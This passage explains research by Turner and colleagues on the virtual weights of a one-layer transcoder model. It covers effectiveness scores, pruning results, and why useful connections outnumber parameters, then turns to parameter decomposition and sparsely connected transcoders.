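Turner and colleagues gave each virtual weight two scores. Its helpfulness is how much the average loss rises when they delete it. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the predicted probabilities, for better or worse. For a virtual weight w that leads directly to output token j, the effectiveness is

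```
½ w² × average of s² p_j (1 − p_j)
```

where s is the strength of the source (1 if it is a token that is present) and p_j is the probability that the model gives to token j. A large weight to a token that the model already considers almost impossible has little effect, so "utions" scores low. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the best weights from "IN".

When Turner and colleagues deleted the least effective 70% of the virtual weights, the loss rose by only 0.01 nats, and deleting 85% raised it by 0.07. The model's full loss is 3.38 nats, so most of the virtual weights hardly matter. But performance became much worse when they kept only 1%, which is about as many weights as the original model has parameters.

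Effectiveness only partly separates helpful weights from harmful ones. The most effective weights were all helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range. Measuring helpfulness directly for the whole model would have taken too much computation, so Turner and colleagues measured it for a random sample of 7,765 weights. About 48% were helpful on average, which would be about 158 million in the full model. Many of these have tiny effects, and some may look helpful only by chance. Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.4% of all weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness. That is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of original parameters.

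### More connections than parameters

An m×n matrix has at most mn independent pieces, so the one-layer model has at most 2.9 million in total. That is too few for eight million useful connections to each have an independent piece of the original weights. In many cases, changing one connection must change others too, just as no change to 5I can affect only one entry of its table.

This rules out one piece per connection, but a small number of mechanisms could still produce all the connections. A rank-one piece u vᵀ contributes (g_j·u)(v·f_i) to the virtual weight from feature i to feature j, so a single piece can create many virtual weights. For example, with 500 Spanish tokens, one mechanism that reads "this is a Spanish word" and writes "the next word is Spanish" would create 250,000 helpful virtual weights, connecting each Spanish token to all 500.

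Turner and colleagues also suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units. They suggest that the model may group tokens by language or part of speech, and that a description using those groups could be much sparser. Several transcoder features also mixed unrelated meanings, and a better transcoder might need fewer connections. The number of helpful weights therefore depends on the chosen units and isn't a count of the model's mechanisms.

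Parameter decomposition is one way to look for better units, but it doesn't remove the interference. Turner and colleagues point out that when a piece in one layer writes to the residual stream and a piece in a later layer reads from it, their overlap is also a virtual weight, and they expect the same kinds of interference there.

Researchers can also train for sparse connections from the start. *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes transcoders in which two units are either connected or not, so researchers don't have to choose a cutoff for weak connections afterward. This makes the replacement easier to read, but the same doubts remain about whether it works the way the model does.

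Shi and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether parameter decomposition can separate intended connections from interference when both are known. The harder toy model of Olah and colleagues would suit this test, because its designers chose the 128×128 matrix of connections that the network has to imitate.
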